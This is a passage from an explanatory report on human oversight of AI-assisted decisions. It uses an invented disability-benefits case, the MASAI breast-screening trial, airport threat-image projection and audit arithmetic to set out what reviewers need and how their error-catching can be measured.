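AI can also direct human attention without deciding any case alone. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial in Sánchez's review, worked this way. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images, or to screening with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

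The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were instructed to turn on the marks showing suspicious areas only at the end of the reading. They could also send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Women whose examinations the software failed to analyse, 342 in all, got the standard procedure.

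The radiologists had the evidence and experience that the caseworker lacked. They saw the original images without relying on the AI, so they could find a cancer that it had missed. Most of them had years of experience and read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

With AI support, the radiologists found more cancers and did 44% fewer readings, about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1, with no significant increase in false alarms.

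*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results a year later. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This difference could easily be chance, but the trial's purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

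The higher number of cancers caught needs some care, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless, and this is evidence against the second possibility.

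The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the images, since the AI group had both.

Other evidence suggests that removing the radiologist from the lower-scored examinations would be risky. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used past examinations with known outcomes. The older of the two versions it tested gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers. If radiologists had read only the examinations with the top score, they would not have seen about one in eight of the cancers they found.

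The benefits office could do something similar, with one caseworker reading every file and a second reading the riskiest. But MASAI saved work because every examination in Swedish screening already received two full readings. The office's caseworkers review only some claims, for four minutes each, so giving every file even one proper reading would cost far more than the office spends now.

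## What must a reviewer have, and how can the review be tested?

A better deferral rule sends the caseworker fewer and more suitable claims, but she will still judge them badly if she has only four minutes, a summary and two buttons. The failures described so far suggest that she needs six things. The table lists them beside the conditions that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes for effective oversight in high-risk uses.

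| The reviewer needs | What goes wrong without it | Closest condition in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| The original evidence | A summary leaves out the rheumatologist's letter | The right information is available |
| A way to get more evidence | She can't phone the doctor or the claimant | The right information is available |
| Relevant expertise | She can't tell what a rare disease does to people | She interprets the information correctly |
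| Enough time | She reads six pages out of 140 | She notices the information |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | A reversal costs her a long form or a missed target | She is able to act |
| A third option besides yes and no | She has to guess | A workable action exists |

The framework that Gaube and colleagues wrote after a 2025 research seminar in Germany separates having information from noticing it, which usefully corrects the list of six. An office could give the caseworker the whole file but mention the unreadable page only in small grey type at the bottom of the screen, where it is easy to miss.

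Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, a caseworker corrects a single claim. In the systemic layer, someone looks at many claims together and changes the software or the working conditions. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A caseworker who finds an unreadable page can fix only that claim, but an analyst who finds 400 such pages can get the scanner replaced. The caseworker therefore needs a way to report the problem to the analyst, and the framework includes one.

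They turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people could both be assigned to oversee the system and neither end up responsible. The template can evidently expose flaws in a written plan, but nobody has measured whether organisations that fill it in catch more errors.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications of language models. It found that writers often call for human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule, and that they argue for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring them.

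### The disability claim, redesigned

With these requirements met, the invented claim could go like this:

1. Before it scores the claim, the software counts the pages it could read. It found no text on page 87, so it sends that page to a clerk. The clerk can make out the letterhead of a rheumatology clinic but not the text.
2. The deferral rule sends the claim to a caseworker, because she can phone the clinic and the software can't. She has an hour and the full file.
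3. Her screen shows a message about the open question, without a score or a recommended answer.
4. She asks the clinic for a clean copy of the letter and phones the claimant.
5. She awards the benefit, refuses it, waits for evidence or marks the claim "Unresolved". Each choice takes the same amount of work.
6. If the claim is still unresolved after three weeks, a named senior official decides it.

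The message in the third step might read as follows.

| Part of the message | Text |
|---|---|
| Question in doubt | How long can the claimant stand? |
| Evidence for eligibility | Page 4, claim form: "I can't stand long enough to cook." |
| Evidence against | Page 31, family doctor's note from two years ago: "pain moderate, walks unaided." |
| Not checked | Page 87, a letter from a rheumatology clinic that neither the software nor the clerk could read. Nobody has spoken to the claimant. |
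| What might settle it | A clean copy of the letter. The clinic's phone number is on page 12. |
| If you can't settle it | Choose "Unresolved" and give the reason. The head of claims will decide by 14 May. |

The "Not checked" row matters most because it replaces the old summary's false statement, "no specialist care". The page numbers let the caseworker verify the other rows quickly, and leaving out the score prevents it from anchoring the caseworker's judgment.

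The software still chooses which evidence to list, and it could choose badly, so the caseworker needs the full file as well as the message.

The handling of an unresolved claim depends on why nobody can resolve it. The head of claims orders a new examination if the clinic has lost the letter, and applies the office's published default if no evidence could settle the matter. An unclear rule goes to the policy team. The log records that the head of claims decided and what evidence was missing. This puts the risk of blame on someone who has some control over the conditions.

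The redesign is expensive. Reviewing 1,000 escalated claims takes about 67 hours at four minutes each, and 1,000 hours at an hour each. Even if better routing cut the number of claims to 400, the office would pay for six times as many hours as before. Experiments support parts of the design, but nobody has tested the whole, so the office would have to test it itself.

### Evidence for the usual remedies

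An office that can't afford the full redesign might try a cheaper measure, such as telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants sorted pictures of fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, which all had the same mix of cells. The table shows how often people got those ten wrong.

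| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the message | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| First (same students) | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| Second (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% | about 30% |
| Third (243 people online) | The same as in the second | 32% | 35% |

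The third experiment repeated the second and added a comparison group that had no AI. This time, the warning made no detectable difference while the AI was giving advice. The comparison group got only 4% of the same samples wrong.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to state an AI's error rate than its accuracy. They may be right, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. The warnings in that experiment didn't seem to make people worse on the samples where the AI was right, so a warning is probably harmless, but it isn't reliable enough to count as a safeguard. In their commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) similarly warn against relying on doctors' watchfulness.

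A second reader costs more. The EU's AI Act will require at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anybody acts on it. The law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Two people who each catch half of the errors catch 75% together if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss the same ones. If either of them can overturn an output, two readers who each wrongly overturn 5% of correct outputs could overturn nearly 10% together.

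In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and people may behave differently from AI systems. But the missing letter in the benefits case is also an omission, and a second caseworker who reads the same summary has no better chance of noticing it. She would be more useful if she started from different material, for instance by phoning the claimant before reading anything.

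Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which is some indirect evidence for giving reviewers fewer, larger decisions. There is little evidence on how long people can keep checking. EU rules let airport staff inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time, but according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how their performance changes over that time.

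*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how limiting the number of checks limits what a reviewer can catch. An AI reviewer had to find one wrong figure planted in a financial draft, and could look up individual lines of the company's accounts. With one lookup it caught a third of the planted errors, and with nine it caught all of them. The paper warns that this isn't direct evidence about people, but the same limit applies to them. A caseworker who has time for six pages can't catch an error on the seventh, so spending an hour on one claim could be more useful than spending four minutes on each of fifteen.

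Automated checks are better than human review for routine actions with clear rules. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did, although Anthropic gave no comparable figures for false alarms. In the benefits office, software could check every claim for unread pages, duplicated documents and impossible dates without getting tired.

This would also free some expensive human time. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. He recommends matching the amount of review to the effect on the customer, the money at stake, the uncertainty and whether the action can be undone. His company sells software to banks, so he has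 an interest in less review, but the criteria are sensible. A refused benefit, for example, does more damage than a misfiled document and takes longer to put right.

Regular practice without the AI could protect reviewers' skills, though direct evidence is scarce. In the last part of their third experiment, Vicente and Matute switched the AI off and had everyone continue alone. People who had used the AI without a warning still misjudged 24% of the samples it used to get wrong. The figure was 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. So errors fell once the AI was off, but some people went on making its mistakes. Turning the software off may therefore not be enough, and an office that wants independent judgement from its caseworkers should also give them feedback on their practice claims.

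### What an approval rate hides

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking a review step. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and have a way to intervene, or run an empirical test to measure whether they detect and correct wrong outputs. The checklist is much cheaper, but the original benefits office could pass it after one afternoon of training, since its caseworkers already have a "Reverse" button. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

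Managers often already know what share of outputs reviewers approve, but this is a very poor measure of how well they review. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 outputs at random also approves 97%, but on average she catches only about one error (3% of 30 is 0.9) and wrongly rejects about 29 correct outputs.

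| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Errors caught, out of 30 | 30 | about 1 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 0 | about 29 |
| Final accuracy on yes-or-no decisions | 100% | about 94% |

Accuracy would have been 97% with no reviewer. Kasneci and Kasneci write that a high share of unchanged approvals could mean a strong model or a ceremonial review. They recommend testing whether reviewers have the power to find errors, not whether they complete their reviews.

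### Planting errors

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports have done this for years. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the planted picture removed.

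Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted their results in the covert tests. This is better evidence than exists for most tests of reviewers, because it connects an artificial test with performance on real objects. An earlier, smaller study had found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

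The benefits office could plant errors by taking closed claims whose right answers it knows, changing the names and putting them back in the queue with a wrong output. No real claimant would wait for these decisions or receive a letter about them. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a letter on page 87, because a caseworker who catches every wrong date might still not notice that something is missing.

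Somebody also has to check that each planted error is really an error. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models can spot flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments. Its reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder one. They then judged whether the planted flaw was fair and consequential. Two senior caseworkers could check altered claims in the same way.

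If caseworkers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but chance affects the result. The standard error is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 50% to 70%. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, it would run from about 55% to 65%. These intervals assume that each planted error is caught independently and with the same probability. If the caseworkers differ a lot, or many of the planted errors are alike, the true uncertainty is larger.

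The test also needs outputs without errors, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override correct ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) mixes 45 altered copies of scientific papers with 15 clean ones. It checks each complaint about a clean copy, since a published paper may contain a mistake that nobody planted.

How many clean claims the office needs depends on how accurate the software is. On claims where it is right 62% of the time, a caseworker who catches 50% of errors improves the results as long as she spoils fewer than about 31% of correct outputs. Fifty clean claims would usually be enough to establish that. On claims where the software is right 99% of the time, a caseworker who catches 60% of errors has to spoil fewer than about 0.6% of correct outputs. To be reasonably sure of that, the office would need to see her review about 500 clean claims without spoiling one.

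### What seeding costs, and how people can game it

Airport screeners see many bags, and those in the study saw an average of about 1,650 planted images each. A caseworker who reviews eight claims a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, would need almost two years to see 100 of those errors. A team of 20 would see that many in about a month, so the office can test the team much sooner than it can test one person.

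Reviewing 100 planted claims takes 100 hours. If preparing and checking each one takes another two hours, the whole test takes 300 hours, or about 9% of the team's working time that month. This is a lot, but an office that skips the test won't know whether its review works.

Individual scores need particular care. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners caught fewer than 90% of them on average. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, and the rest is noise. They note that experts on testing recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a result has consequences for the person. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability *r*₂ of a test that is *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*₁:

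*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images in total, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. The figures for benefits claims could be quite different, but a manager who disciplined a caseworker for missing two of five planted errors would mostly be punishing them for bad luck.

Penalties also encourage gaming. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. A caseworker who is penalised for missing planted errors but not for reversing correct outputs will do best by reversing anything slightly odd. Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted errors. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Managers are also tempted to plant easy errors so that they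 can report a high catch rate. Somebody outside the team should therefore choose the errors and replace them regularly.

Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. Airports plant threats partly for that reason. A single test week would therefore overstate the reviewers' usual catch rate if nobody planted errors for the rest of the year. Planting a few errors all the time would be better, and would also give caseworkers the prompt feedback that real claims rarely provide.

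### Tests that use real decisions

Planted errors are most useful where real ones are rare. Among claims that score 62%, about 38 in 100 outputs are wrong, so the office can learn more by sampling its real decisions.

In a blind re-review, a second person decides a claim again from the full file, without seeing the software's answer or the first caseworker's. Imagine that caseworkers have handled 1,000 claims scored "ineligible", confirming 800 refusals and reversing 200. Auditors re-decide 100 claims from each group. They find that 25 of the 100 confirmed refusals were wrong and that 90 of the 100 reversals were right. Scaled up, that means:

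- 200 wrong refusals that caseworkers confirmed, and 600 right ones
- 180 wrong refusals that they corrected, and 20 right ones that they spoiled

The catch rate is 180 out of 380, or 47%, and the wrongful override rate is 20 out of 620, or 3%. Review has raised accuracy from 62% to 78%. The office needed both the confirmed refusals and the reversals to work out these figures.

This depends on the auditors being right. If they can't read page 87 either, they will confirm the refusal and the error will stay hidden. They should have more time than the caseworkers and permission to phone people. Preferably, they shouldn't use the software in their own work, in case they have learned to make the same mistakes.

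Logs are cheaper than audits. They can record how long the caseworker spent, which pages she opened, whom she phoned and why she reversed an output. They can show that she didn't properly review a case, though not that her decision was right. If she confirms 40 refusals in an hour without opening a file, the log is enough to show that she added no evidence. However, caseworkers who know what the log records can leave a file open without reading it.

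The office can also track what happens after its decisions. Appeals, later medical reports and recovered payments show real harm, and Gaube and colleagues think the effectiveness of oversight should be judged by such harm. But this information arrives late and is skewed, because much of it depends on who appeals. The office could partly correct the skew by contacting a random sample of refused claimants and offering to review their cases again.

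Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. It seems reasonable to repeat them at least after a software update or a large staff change, because either could make the old catch rate meaningless.

### When a review step fails

The benefits office should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results, or managers will be tempted to explain a bad result away. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend deciding in advance what level of failure would make an organisation stop using a system or return to an earlier version. The office might require caseworkers to add at least five correct decisions per 100 claims, since a smaller gain wouldn't justify their hours.

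If caseworkers fail the test, the office should first find out why. If they never opened the page that mattered, they probably lacked time or the screen didn't direct them to it. If they opened it and still confirmed the refusal, they may lack expertise, trust the software too much or fear the consequences of reversing it. The office can then fix that problem and test again with new errors.

Weak review is worth fixing because it can waste good software. In the simulation of US food assistance, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* separately lowered the AI's success at finding errors and the staff's success at correcting the ones it flagged. Both changes did about the same damage. With ordinary reviews added, 25 jurisdictions reached the target when the AI did worse, and 24 did when the staff did worse.

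If the review fails again, the office shouldn't keep it and go on telling claimants that a member of staff considered their case. For claims where the software is right 99% of the time, the office could let the software decide, if the law allows that, and put the money into appeals. For claims where the software is right 62% of the time, this approach would leave far too many wrong refusals. The office would have to let people decide those claims from the full file, or stop refusing them until it had a review that worked. A caseworker whose job is to hear claimants could stay in either case.

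The office also owes a new review to people whose claims went through the failed one. It can't reopen every claim at once, but it can start with refusals where the software failed to read part of the file. A database search would find these in minutes. In the invented case, that search would lead someone to the rheumatologist's letter before the claimant had to hire a lawyer.
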